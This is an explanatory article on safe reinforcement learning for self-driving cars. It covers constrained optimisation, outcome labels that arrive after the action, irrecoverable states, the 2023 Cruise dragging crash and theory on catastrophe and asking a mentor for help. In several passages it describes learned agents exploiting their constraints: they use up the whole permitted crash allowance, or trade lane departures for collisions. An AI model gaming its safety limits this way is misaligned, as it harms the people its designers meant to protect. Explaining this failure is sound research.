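# Learning safety constraints for self-driving agents from labels that arrive after the action

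## How driving agents are trained under a safety constraint

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for what follows. This can produce a driving program without anyone writing down the right manoeuvre for every situation, but the program learns partly from its mistakes, and a mistake in a car can kill someone. Safe reinforcement learning tries to limit such mistakes, most often by counting unsafe events separately from the score and keeping the count under a limit. In many systems, the count comes from labels that a sensor, a simulator or a person attaches afterwards to record that the car hit something or left the road, or that a reviewer rejected the drive.

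### One car, one obstacle

A car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) with a stationary obstacle 60 metres ahead in its lane. The *agent* is the program that drives the car. Ten times a second it receives a description of the situation, called the *state*, which in this example is the distance to the obstacle, the car's speed and its position across the lane. It responds with an *action*, which is a steering angle and a command to accelerate or brake. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters.

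After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number the designer chose to express the purpose of the drive. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses a driving simulator in which the reward at each step is ten times the distance the car has advanced. The agent loses 1 for going off the road, driving backward or straying from the centre of the lane, and 100 for a collision. An *episode* is one complete run, which in the example ends when the car passes the obstacle or hits it.

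The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given moment onward. Most methods discount it, multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), $\gamma = 0.95$ at ten steps a second corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. The obstacle is four seconds away at constant speed, so a collision penalty of 100 counts for only about 13 now. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it counts for about 67.

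A *value function* gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows a given policy from then on. The agent estimates this function from experience, which lets a crash affect decisions well before the point of impact. After some collisions, the estimated value of being 10 metres from the obstacle at full speed drops, then the value at 20 metres, until braking early has a higher estimated value than braking late. Many algorithms also store past steps (state, action, reward, next state) in a *replay buffer* and sample from it repeatedly, so one collision can be used in many updates. Others learn only from the latest batch of drives and then discard it.

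### Replacing a price with a limit

A policy that crashes can still score higher overall, despite losing 100 points per collision, if it gains enough elsewhere. Suppose one policy swerves past the obstacle at full speed, earns 100 points per drive before any crash penalty, and crashes in 4 drives out of 100. A second policy slows down first, earns 80, and crashes in 1 drive out of 200. After the penalty, the fast policy averages 96 points and the cautious one 79.5, so training favours the fast one. The cautious policy scores higher only if the penalty exceeds about 571 points, a figure the designer could not work out without knowing both crash rates beforehand.

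The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a model usually traced to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, lets the designer state the tolerable amount of harm directly. A Markov decision process is the set-up described above, with the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a *cost*, a second number, separate from the reward, that counts unsafe events. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, write the problem as

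$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ is a drive that the policy produces, and $R$ and $C$ are the reward and cost of action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the drives the policy might produce, and $b$ is the limit. The expected reward is $J_r(\pi)$ and the expected cost is $J_c(\pi)$.

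The most common way to solve the problem, according to the motion-planning paper *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), is the Lagrangian method. It folds the limit into the objective through a number $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-b\big).$$

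Here $\lambda$ is again the penalty per unit of cost, but now the algorithm sets it. Training alternates between improving the policy under the current $\lambda$ and updating $\lambda$. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the update as $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-b)$, where $\alpha$ is a step size and $\lambda$ may not fall below zero. The penalty rises while the policy exceeds the limit $b$ and falls once the policy is under it.

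The two policies above give an example. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1, $b = 0.01$ (one crash per hundred drives), $\alpha = 1000$, and $\lambda$ is updated after every 100 drives, leaving aside discounting and sampling error. Starting from zero, $\lambda$ rises by 30 a round while the fast policy is in use, and passes 571 after twenty rounds. By then the car has crashed about 80 times. The cautious policy takes over and $\lambda$ falls by 5 a round. After six rounds the fast policy returns for one round, which raises $\lambda$ above 571 again. Over each cycle of 700 drives the car crashes seven times on average, exactly the rate the limit allows. Real training changes the policy gradually instead of switching between two fixed ones, but it has the same lag and also tends to settle at the limit.

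### What the limit permits, and when it starts to bind

The seven crashes per cycle follow from the formula. If the agent may mix the two policies, the best mixture under this limit takes the fast pass in one drive out of seven, because that uses up the whole allowance. A limit on an average permits some crashes whenever $b$ is above zero, and the optimal policy will tend to use that allowance wherever doing so increases reward.

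Some published driving work sets the limit on expected cost above zero. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*, Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020) trained three simulated cars to cross an intersection without traffic lights. They assigned a cost of 50 to a collision and set the limit at 5, which permits one collision in every ten runs if discounting is ignored. They also counted results closer to the limit as better, reasoning that safety and reward trade off against each other. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) also defines the acceptable cost as a number greater than zero.

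Setting $b$ to zero would require that no unsafe event ever happen, because costs cannot be negative here and so can average zero only if they are always zero. *AutoCost* (2023) likewise equates a zero limit in expectation with safety in every state. In traffic, there may be no policy that meets this limit, since another driver can hit a car that is being driven correctly. Even where such a policy exists, a learner may not find it. Chirra and colleagues gave a Lagrangian method the true cost function and a limit of zero on several simulated robot tasks. In its best run, the method still broke the constraint at 0.4 percent of steps on one task and 3.91 percent on another.

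Averaging cost over whole drives also hides when danger occurs because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an agent can break a constraint at particular moments while its total cost stays under the limit. Some methods therefore learn a separate multiplier for each state. One is Feasible Actor Critic, which the driving paper *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes as a remedy for constraints averaged over a drive. These multipliers still respond to estimates of cost under the current policy, which leaves a problem of timing.

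The standard method estimates the term $J_c(\pi)$ in the update from drives the agent has already made, so the penalty can respond to costs only after they appear. It also responds slowly, partly by design. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) note that proofs of convergence rely on changing the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so the agent may go through many constraint-breaking policies before the penalty takes full effect. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) had already concluded that the method may not suit problems where safety during training is crucial. For driving in particular, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) object in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that methods of this type guarantee safety only after training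 has converged.

Better algorithms reduce the violations. Stooke and colleagues made the multiplier also respond to how fast the cost is changing, which damped the swings in their simulated tasks. Wen and colleagues used a different solver that limits how much the policy can change in one update, and their simulated cars stayed in lane throughout training. In the intersection task, however, the expected cost with the same solver declined over training and hovered around the limit. Both approaches still rely on observed costs for their estimates.

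### The labels that supply the cost

Everything so far has taken the cost $C$ as given. In driving it usually rests on one or more of four kinds of label:

- A collision flag. In the simulator that Hu and colleagues used, contact with a vehicle, cone, roadblock or warning sign adds a cost of 1.
- A road or lane departure. Hu and colleagues charged 1 for this as well; Wen and colleagues, in a lane-keeping task, charged 100.
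- A traffic violation. Chirra and colleagues counted speeding and driving backward.
- A reviewer's verdict. A person or a monitoring program accepts or rejects a finished drive, or a stretch of one.

These are all *outcome labels*, which mark behavior as safe or unsafe based on what happened after the agent acted. A reviewer's verdict on all or part of a drive is a *trajectory label*, and it does not identify which action was at fault. The first two kinds of outcome label are also standard measures for evaluating finished systems. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 peer-reviewed papers that used the driving simulator CARLA, and lists collision rate and lane deviation among the most common metrics.

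The numbers attached to the labels reflect judgements about how serious each event is. If a collision and a lane departure are both assigned a 1, ten collisions count the same toward the limit as ten lane departures, and a policy can stay under the limit by trading one for the other. Hu and colleagues saw something similar in one of the methods they tested, whose agent often left the lane to avoid other cars.

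### Why learn the constraint at all

A collision flag is easy to write as a formula. It is harder to write one for conduct that is unsafe without ending in a crash, or that breaks a simple rule for a good reason. Chirra and colleagues give aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes as examples of the first kind. A cost function for aggressive lane changes would have to include the positions of all the surrounding vehicles and pedestrians, which makes it hard to write and slow to compute at every step of a detailed simulation. It would also have to define "aggressive", and people disagree about what counts. Even their own hand-written rule for being too close to another car involves arbitrary choices. It combines the distances along and across the road in an exponential formula with four constants and a cut-off of 0.4, and it leaves out how fast the gap is closing.

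Low and colleagues give the opposite example, a car that briefly leaves its lane to avoid a pothole or an animal. Time spent outside the lane is easy to measure but hard to turn into a cost with a fixed limit, because the same deviation may be acceptable at low speed around an obstacle and unacceptable at high speed on a clear road, or in bad weather. A reviewer who watches the drive can still judge whether it was acceptable, so both RLSF (Chirra and colleagues) and TraCeS (Low and colleagues) infer the cost from such verdicts. Chirra and colleagues ask reviewers only for a label of "safe" or "unsafe", since people answer less consistently when they must give a number. They collect the labels between rounds of training because the agent may have to act in real time.

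The case for learning the constraint is plausible, but so far it rests more on examples like these than on measurement. In the main experiments of both papers, a script produced the labels from an existing cost function, which tests whether labels can stand in for a known cost. There is little evidence on whether reviewers can reliably label what nobody can write down. Low and colleagues ran a small study with a human annotator, who marked whether a simulated running robot fell within 150 steps, but that is a much simpler judgement than whether an overtake was reckless.

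### Simulation, recordings and the road

What it takes to obtain a label depends on where the agent drives. In simulation, a crash uses some computing time, and the agent can restart immediately. Most reinforcement learning for driving happens in simulation, and it remains an open question how well the result transfers to real traffic.

Training on recorded drives causes no crashes because the learner doesn't control a car while it learns. The simplest version, imitation learning, copies the recorded driver's actions. Hu and colleagues write that the copy does well in situations that resemble the recordings but worse in new ones, where small errors accumulate. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the rewards and costs in the log, but the log has no labels for actions the driver didn't take, such as a swerve.

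On the road, an outcome label comes from a real event. Wen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there had been little work on real vehicles, and that a main reason was that nobody could guarantee the policy's safety. One exception is a car that Kendall and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning in real-world conditions, which Hu and colleagues say could drive in simple environments. In 2025, Delavari and colleagues still listed safety guarantees and the transfer from simulation to the road among the field's persistent challenges.

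## What it means for a safety label to come after the action

In driving experiments, agents mostly receive only the value of the cost function $C(s_t,a_t)$, and they receive it after acting. An agent that had the function itself could calculate an action's cost before taking it, so the usual notation makes safety labels seem available earlier than they are. In the simulations by Wen and colleagues, for example, cars observe a risk signal at each step, which usually takes a large value when the car moves into an unsafe state.

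An outcome label for the action $a_t$ therefore depends on the next state $s_{t+1}$, and sometimes on much later states. A verdict given in advance, while the action is only proposed, depends only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. Both can be stored as a state and an action with a 0 or a 1 attached, so the kind of label can't be identified from the dataset's format.

### Verdicts before execution, and verdicts on whole drives

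In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) put a person between the agent and its environment. At each step the person sees the state and the agent's proposed action. If the action looks catastrophic, the person blocks it and sends a safe one instead, and the system stores the state and the proposed action with the label "blocked". This label can be collected without a catastrophe happening, but it rests on a prediction, whereas an outcome label rests on something that happened. Because the blocked action never runs, nobody finds out whether it would have ended badly.

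The term "post-posed shield" is more confusing. A shield is a component that checks actions against a stated constraint. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) described two kinds. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. "Post" therefore means after the choice, but before the car moves. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the term this way. Its shield allows an action only if a proven fallback controller could take over from every state the action might lead to. The review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls the same arrangement "post-shielding".

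A reviewer's trajectory label is an outcome label, but unlike a collision flag, it isn't tied to a specific moment. At ten decisions a second, an "unsafe" label on a one-minute drive covers 600 actions. However, a reviewer can reject a drive even when there was no collision to flag.

A cost function learned from outcome labels can judge new actions in advance, but the evidence behind it still came after earlier actions.

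### Thirteen decisions too late

Take the stationary obstacle 60 metres ahead again, but with the car now travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). It can brake at 8 m/s², the brakes respond at once, and traffic on both sides rules out a swerve. From speed $v$ with deceleration $a$, the car needs a distance of

$$d_{\text{stop}}=\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{20^2}{2\times 8}=25\ \text{m}$$

to stop. It can therefore drive on for 35 metres, which takes 1.75 seconds, before braking is too late. If it never brakes, it hits the obstacle at 3.0 seconds.

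The agent decides every tenth of a second. It can still stop at 1.7 seconds, with 26 metres left, but not at 1.8 seconds, with 24 metres left. The collision flag arrives 13 decisions after the last one that could have prevented the crash.

| Full braking starts at | Distance left | Speed at impact | Collision flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 s | 26 m | none, stops 1 m short | 0 |
| 1.8 s | 24 m | 4.0 m/s | 1 |
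| 2.0 s | 20 m | 8.9 m/s | 1 |
| 2.5 s | 10 m | 15.5 m/s | 1 |
| 2.9 s | 2 m | 19.2 m/s | 1 |
| never | – | 20 m/s | 1 |

An algorithm that attaches the label to the last state and action before the event would label the action at 2.9 seconds, although full braking at that point would only have cut the impact speed from 20 to 19.2 m/s. The decision that mattered was to keep going at 1.7 seconds, which looks no different in the log from the harmless decisions before it.

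A late label involves two delays. The *reporting delay* runs from an action to its label. It is a tenth of a second for the action at 2.9 seconds, and a day for a reviewer who watches the recording the next day. The *last-chance delay* runs from the last moment when harm was avoidable to the label. Better sensors and quicker reviewers shorten the reporting delay, but they can't bring the last-chance delay below the time the car needs to cover its stopping distance at constant speed, which is $v/2a$, or 1.25 seconds in the example. On a wet road that halves the deceleration to 4 m/s², this minimum is 2.5 seconds.

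Braking too late to avoid a crash delays the label further, because the slowing car takes longer to reach the obstacle. A car that begins to brake at 1.8 seconds hits the obstacle at 3.8 seconds, 21 decisions after its last chance to avoid it. It hits at a fifth of the speed and with 4 percent of the energy of a car that never braked, but gets the same flag. A designer could reward late braking by making the cost depend on impact speed, though the label would still come after the crash.

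### States that are already lost

Some outcomes that the labels mark are minor, such as drifting over a lane line, which the car can correct by moving back. A catastrophe, such as a pedestrian's death, is an outcome that later good behaviour cannot undo or make up for.

Researchers define "catastrophic" in ways that suit their experiments. For Saunders and colleagues, a catastrophic action is one the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car that is still learning may drive slowly but may not hit pedestrians. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, apply the term to states that an optimal policy should visit rarely or never. Neither definition requires the harm to be permanent, and it is never permanent in the video games both groups used in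 their experiments.

From 1.8 seconds on, the car in the example can no longer avoid a collision, though it has not yet hit anything. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls such a state *irrecoverable*. A state $s$ is irrecoverable if it lies outside $S_{\text{unsafe}}$, the set of states that count as safety violations, but every sequence of actions $a_0,a_1,a_2,\dots$ from $s$ eventually leads into $S_{\text{unsafe}}$. For a car that can only brake, these are the states in which the distance left is less than $v^2/2a$. Roboticists have an older name for them, "inevitable collision state", which *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) credits to Fraichard and Asama.

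Thomas and colleagues assume that an engineer can list the violations but not the irrecoverable states, since listing the latter requires knowing how the car responds to its controls. An outcome label such as a collision flag likewise marks only members of $S_{\text{unsafe}}$, so the learner has to infer the irrecoverable states that surround them. They also assume that a violation follows within some fixed number of steps, $H^*$, of entering an irrecoverable state. For a car facing a fixed obstacle, $H^*$ is at most the number of steps the car needs to stop, which at 20 m/s is 25 decisions, or 2.5 seconds.

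The definition is clear-cut because the obstacle stands still and Thomas and colleagues treat the world as deterministic. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) extends it to random transitions, but other road users are harder to handle because whether a state is lost depends on what they do next. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes the worst case and calls a state "dangerous" if the environment could act so as to make a violation unavoidable. By that standard, almost every moment on a two-lane road is dangerous, because an oncoming driver could always swerve across the line.

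Lipton and colleagues use the similar term *danger state* for something else, a state from which a catastrophe can be reached in fewer than a chosen number of steps, whether or not the agent can still avoid it. With a threshold of 20 steps at constant speed, the car in the example enters the danger zone just after 1.0 second and has until 1.7 seconds to react. With a threshold of 10 steps, the zone begins just after 2.0 seconds, when the crash is already certain. The threshold matters for any method that spreads a label back over earlier states. In Lipton and colleagues' experiments, marking too few steps before a catastrophe seemed not to help, because the marks fell only on states where it was inevitable.

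How far back the critical error lies depends largely on speed. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe *locally avoidable* if the agent can avert it by changing course just before it would happen. They contrast this with losing a point in the video game Pong, where the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier, and note that driving has both kinds of catastrophe. With the brakes in the example, a car creeping toward a wall at less than 1.6 m/s has a last-chance delay shorter than one decision, so the action just before the bump is the one at fault. At 20 m/s, the error lies further back. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything could detect a fall.

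After a crash, investigators can sometimes identify the last moment when it could have been avoided. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) does this by working backwards through a recorded drive. At each moment, a solver checks whether any sequence of braking, accelerating and steering within the grip of the tyres would have kept the car clear of the other vehicles, assuming those vehicles kept to their recorded paths. If no such sequence exists, the collision was unavoidable from that moment on.

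The solver in this test knows where every other vehicle went, so it may find an escape that no driver would have had reason to choose at the time. *Simulation and Learning for Urban Mobility* (2019) uses a more practical standard for simulated accidents, the last state from which a particular expert algorithm could still avoid the collision. With a weaker algorithm, that state would come earlier. The last-chance delay therefore depends on the assumed driver's skill as well as on the car and the road.

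### Luck

Even a prompt and accurate outcome label doesn't show whether the decision behind the outcome was safe. As an invented example, suppose a fleet overtakes a million times. One overtake in a hundred is reckless and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a crash. The careful ones have a 1 in 100,000 chance, mostly because of other drivers. The 10,000 reckless overtakes produce about 10 crashes, and so do the 990,000 careful ones. About half of the collision labels therefore go to careful overtakes, while about 9,990 reckless overtakes are labeled "safe".

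Reckless overtakes crash a hundred times as often as careful ones, and value functions estimate averages, so a learner with enough data can still tell the two apart. But a single safe overtake provides almost no information, so the agent learns mainly from crashes, and a single crash may teach it to avoid something it was doing well.

Excluding collisions that were another driver's fault would require someone to decide fault by judging the actions, which the flag was supposed to make unnecessary.

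The same problem affects the evaluation of safety systems. Yan and colleagues count any warning during a collision-free trip as a false alarm. They leave out near misses because they know of no objective way to define one. This choice is defensible for their purpose, but it treats a trip in which the car missed a cyclist by a hand's width the same as a trip on an empty road.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco pulled away from a traffic light while a pedestrian was crossing its lane on the far side of the intersection, against her signal. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that the car sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h in the 2.6 seconds she spent in the lane, because a machine-learned model correctly predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. Koopman argues that the car may still have broken a California rule that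 requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. An outcome label based on collisions would have marked this acceleration as safe.

### The Cruise crash, and a label that was wrong

The pedestrian then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h and fled. The impact carried her onto the Nissan and then into the path of the Cruise car, which struck her at about 30 km/h, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. She survived with severe injuries.

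Cruise (2024) released an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, through a filing with California's utilities regulator. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, but the car issued one only 0.25 seconds before impact. At ten decisions a second, the last chance to avoid the collision came about eight decisions before it.

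Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car should have taken that chance. Exponent concluded that the collision may not have been avoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it either. Koopman replies that it was physically possible to stop in time. The figures seem to support Koopman about the car, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before braking had to begin, which is a long time for a computer. Exponent is more convincing about human drivers, because it estimates that they take two to three seconds to start braking for an unexpected hazard at night. The police report called the Nissan's driver "most at fault". A collision flag can't be used to resolve these questions, because it would have been 1 whatever the answers were.

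What happened next shows that the label itself can be wrong. The car's software has a subsystem that detects a collision, classifies it and selects a response. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, the system "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision". Exponent traced the error to the moment before contact, when the pedestrian was so close and so low that the car's body hid all but a raised leg from its laser sensors. The leg was bent toward the next lane. The subsystem located an impact by where the car had last tracked the object, so it classified this one as a collision with the car's side.

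The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but its response to a side impact was to pull over, out of the way of traffic. It was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept it from recognizing this. It stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then drove about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h with the pedestrian underneath. It stopped because her body was impeding a wheel and the software registered a fault in the car's motion.

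The case is evidence only about labelling, because the Cruise car was not learning from this label. The subsystem correctly registered a collision, so a plain yes-or-no flag would have been correct, but it misidentified where the impact was and what the car had collided with. A learner would need those details to connect the event to a cause, and here they also determined the car's next action. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that the company could have avoided the dragging entirely by having the car wait for a person to confirm before moving again.

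People were slow to get the label right too. The crash happened at 9:29 p.m. Remote operators connected to the car within seconds, and one of them saw it already pulling over, according to interview notes from the following week. At 12:16 a.m., Cruise's communications staff drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. The first company-wide message that the car had dragged the pedestrian went out at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash. A 45-second recording of the dragging had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but the system sent no notification until 6:28 a.m. A reviewer labelling the drive at midnight could easily have called it a collision followed by a correct stop.

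The faulty subsystem had been in Cruise's driverless software since October 2021. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles, and this was their first pedestrian injury. At the estimated rate, the fleet would more likely than not have driven another five million miles before another such collision exposed the fault.

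## Why outcomes alone cannot prevent the first catastrophe

Before the San Francisco crash, outcome labels gave Cruise no warning of the fault in its collision software, because the fleet had never had a crash of that kind. A better learner might have got more out of the same labels, but there is a limit to how much, and it follows from four premises:

1. The learner's only evidence about an action is the outcome of executing it. Nobody advises the learner, and it has no rulebook to consult.
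2. Some outcomes cannot be undone.
3. Outcomes elsewhere say nothing about an action the learner has not tried.
4. The learner has to act at every step, and it knows of no action that is certain to be safe. Stopping in traffic is also an action.

If all four conditions hold, then in some environments the learner must either risk a catastrophe or forgo a good action forever. In others, or with luck, it may never encounter a catastrophe, but it can't tell beforehand which kind of environment it is in.

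### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reduces the difficulty to its simplest case, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of the agent's two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing in the agent's experience shows which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result, because a rule that picks the high-reward action in one version of the problem picks the low-reward action when the rewards are swapped.

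Suppose a self-driving car is on the near track of a two-track railway crossing, with traffic behind it, when an unfamiliar lamp lights up. If the lamp means that a train is coming on the near track, the car must drive on. If it means that a train is coming on the far track, the car must stay where it is. The car has never seen the lamp lit before, so every outcome label it has collected is consistent with both meanings. If the car drives on with probability $q$, its chance of a crash is $q$ when the train is on the far track and $1-q$ when it is on the near one, so for any $q$ the chance of a crash is at least a half in one of the two cases.

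Most situations on the road offer an option that is safe but unrewarding, such as staying behind a slow lorry instead of overtaking it. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) studied a model with such an option. At each step the agent sees a situation and either runs an existing policy ("commits") or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and an agent that abstains never finds out what committing would have earned. They assume that committing earns more than abstaining in familiar situations and that its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from them.

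Now suppose $L = 1$ and the agent faces 1,000 situations, each at a distance of 1,000 from anything familiar. Committing might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time, and both fit what the agent knows. Regret is how much less the agent earns than a reference policy, here the best possible one. If the two cases are equally likely, an agent that ever commits has an expected regret of at least 499.5, because committing even once loses 999 in the bad case, while an agent that never commits has an expected regret of 500, because it misses 1,000 in gains in the good case. Liaw and Plaut prove more generally that when every situation is this unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than in proportion to the number of steps.

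The argument applies to the first catastrophe of each kind. After a self-driving car crashes, the same software is usually still running in the rest of the fleet and can learn from the outcome label. A label from a crash at one kind of railway crossing can therefore help prevent later crashes at similar crossings, but it arrives too late to prevent the first.

### Why a larger crash penalty does not help

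Raising the crash penalty cannot prevent the first crash if an agent learns purely from the rewards it receives, because it receives the penalty only when it crashes. Until then, every reward in its data is the same whether the penalty is 100 points or a billion. Two such learners with the same starting parameters and random numbers, but different penalties, will therefore take identical actions up to and including the one that causes the first crash. A Lagrange multiplier that starts at zero has the same weakness, because it stays at zero until the agent incurs a constraint cost.

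The size of the penalty affects behaviour before the first crash only if the learner predicts crashes. Suppose overtaking gains 20 points and the learner estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that it ends in a crash. A penalty above 20,000 points will then stop it from overtaking. The learner could get that estimate from the outcomes of similar manoeuvres, a model of traffic or advice, but each of these contradicts one of the premises. It could also treat every untried action as risky. In that case a large enough penalty rules out all new actions, including the good ones, and the learner avoids the risk of catastrophe but permanently loses whatever those actions offered.

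A larger penalty also increases the loss from the first attempt. Liaw and Plaut prove that one incautious attempt can have infinite expected regret. In their proof, the average distance from familiar situations is infinite, and reward falls steadily with that distance. Any algorithm that always commits on the first step then has infinite expected regret. Standard algorithms for this type of problem do commit on the first step, because they begin by trying every option at least once. An infinite average is an extreme assumption, but a large finite average still gives a large loss by the same calculation.

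### Why a low average is not enough

A common goal in learning theory is regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, so that the average regret per step goes to zero. An agent can meet this goal while its total number of crashes grows without limit. Suppose each crash adds 1 to the regret and the number of crashes grows as $\sqrt{T}$. After a million steps, or about 28 hours of driving at ten decisions a second, the agent has crashed 1,000 times, which is 0.1 percent of steps. After 100 million steps, it has crashed 10,000 times, which is 0.01 percent of steps.

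Such a standard is reasonable where mistakes are minor and reversible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that the usual proofs assume some form of this, either that actions have no permanent effect, that the agent can always recover from them, or that someone resets the agent after each episode. Their stricter standard is that the *total* chance of catastrophe over the whole run should go to zero.

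The stricter standard changes the arithmetic from a sum to a product. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance of a catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet, then the chance of getting through $T$ steps is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without resets, uses the same product for the chance of never entering an irreversible state. A constant risk of one in a million per step leaves a 37 percent chance of surviving a million steps. Even if the risk falls as $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$ from the second step on, with no risk at the first, the product is exactly $1/T$, so a catastrophe is certain in the long run although the average risk per step goes to zero. If the risk falls as $1/t^2$ instead, the chance of survival never drops below one half.

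### Agents that must try everything

A designer could set a weaker goal than low regret and require only that the agent eventually act well from wherever it has ended up. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) showed in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this goal is dangerous if the agent has to meet it in every environment. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, the value of its policy approaches the best value available from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap meets this standard because nothing better is available there.

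Cohen and colleagues first prove that such an agent repeats every course of action endlessly, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it took some course of action five times and then never again. In some possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen, a sixth attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent has to become optimal in that environment too, and it can't distinguish that environment from the real one, so it has to make the sixth attempt. The same reasoning applies to the seventh attempt and every later one.

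If one of those courses of action destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, the chance of surviving $k$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows. The agent avoids this only if it loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world that cannot destroy itself must have lost much of its capacity to act. The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment earns nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that recognized one could stop exploring.

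The theorem rules out a learner that is certain to find every better action and also avoids the fatal ones. It is not a forecast about cars, since a driving agent doesn't need to be optimal in every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues mention self-driving car crashes as a problem that might be expected to go away as AI advances. They also note that AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment by its probability, may decide at some point that further exploration isn't worth the risk. They consider this reasonable, even though AIXI then loses the guarantee of becoming optimal.

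The paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. Instead it hands control to a mentor, more often when it expects to learn more from watching. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. These guarantees apply only to the long run, and Mentee requires calculations over all computable environments, which no real machine could carry out.

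### A mentor is not enough in general

Plaut, Zhu and Russell also let the agent ask for help, but they count every step taken while learning. At step $t$ the agent sees an input $x_t$, which describes its situation. It either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows what the mentor's own policy $\pi^m$ would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given none so far. Regret is then the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's:

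$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

A regret near 0 means the agent is about as safe as the mentor. A regret near 1 means the mentor almost certainly avoids catastrophe and the agent almost certainly doesn't. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality people observe whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want the regret to go to zero as $T$ grows. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, with the share of steps on which it asks for help going to zero as well.

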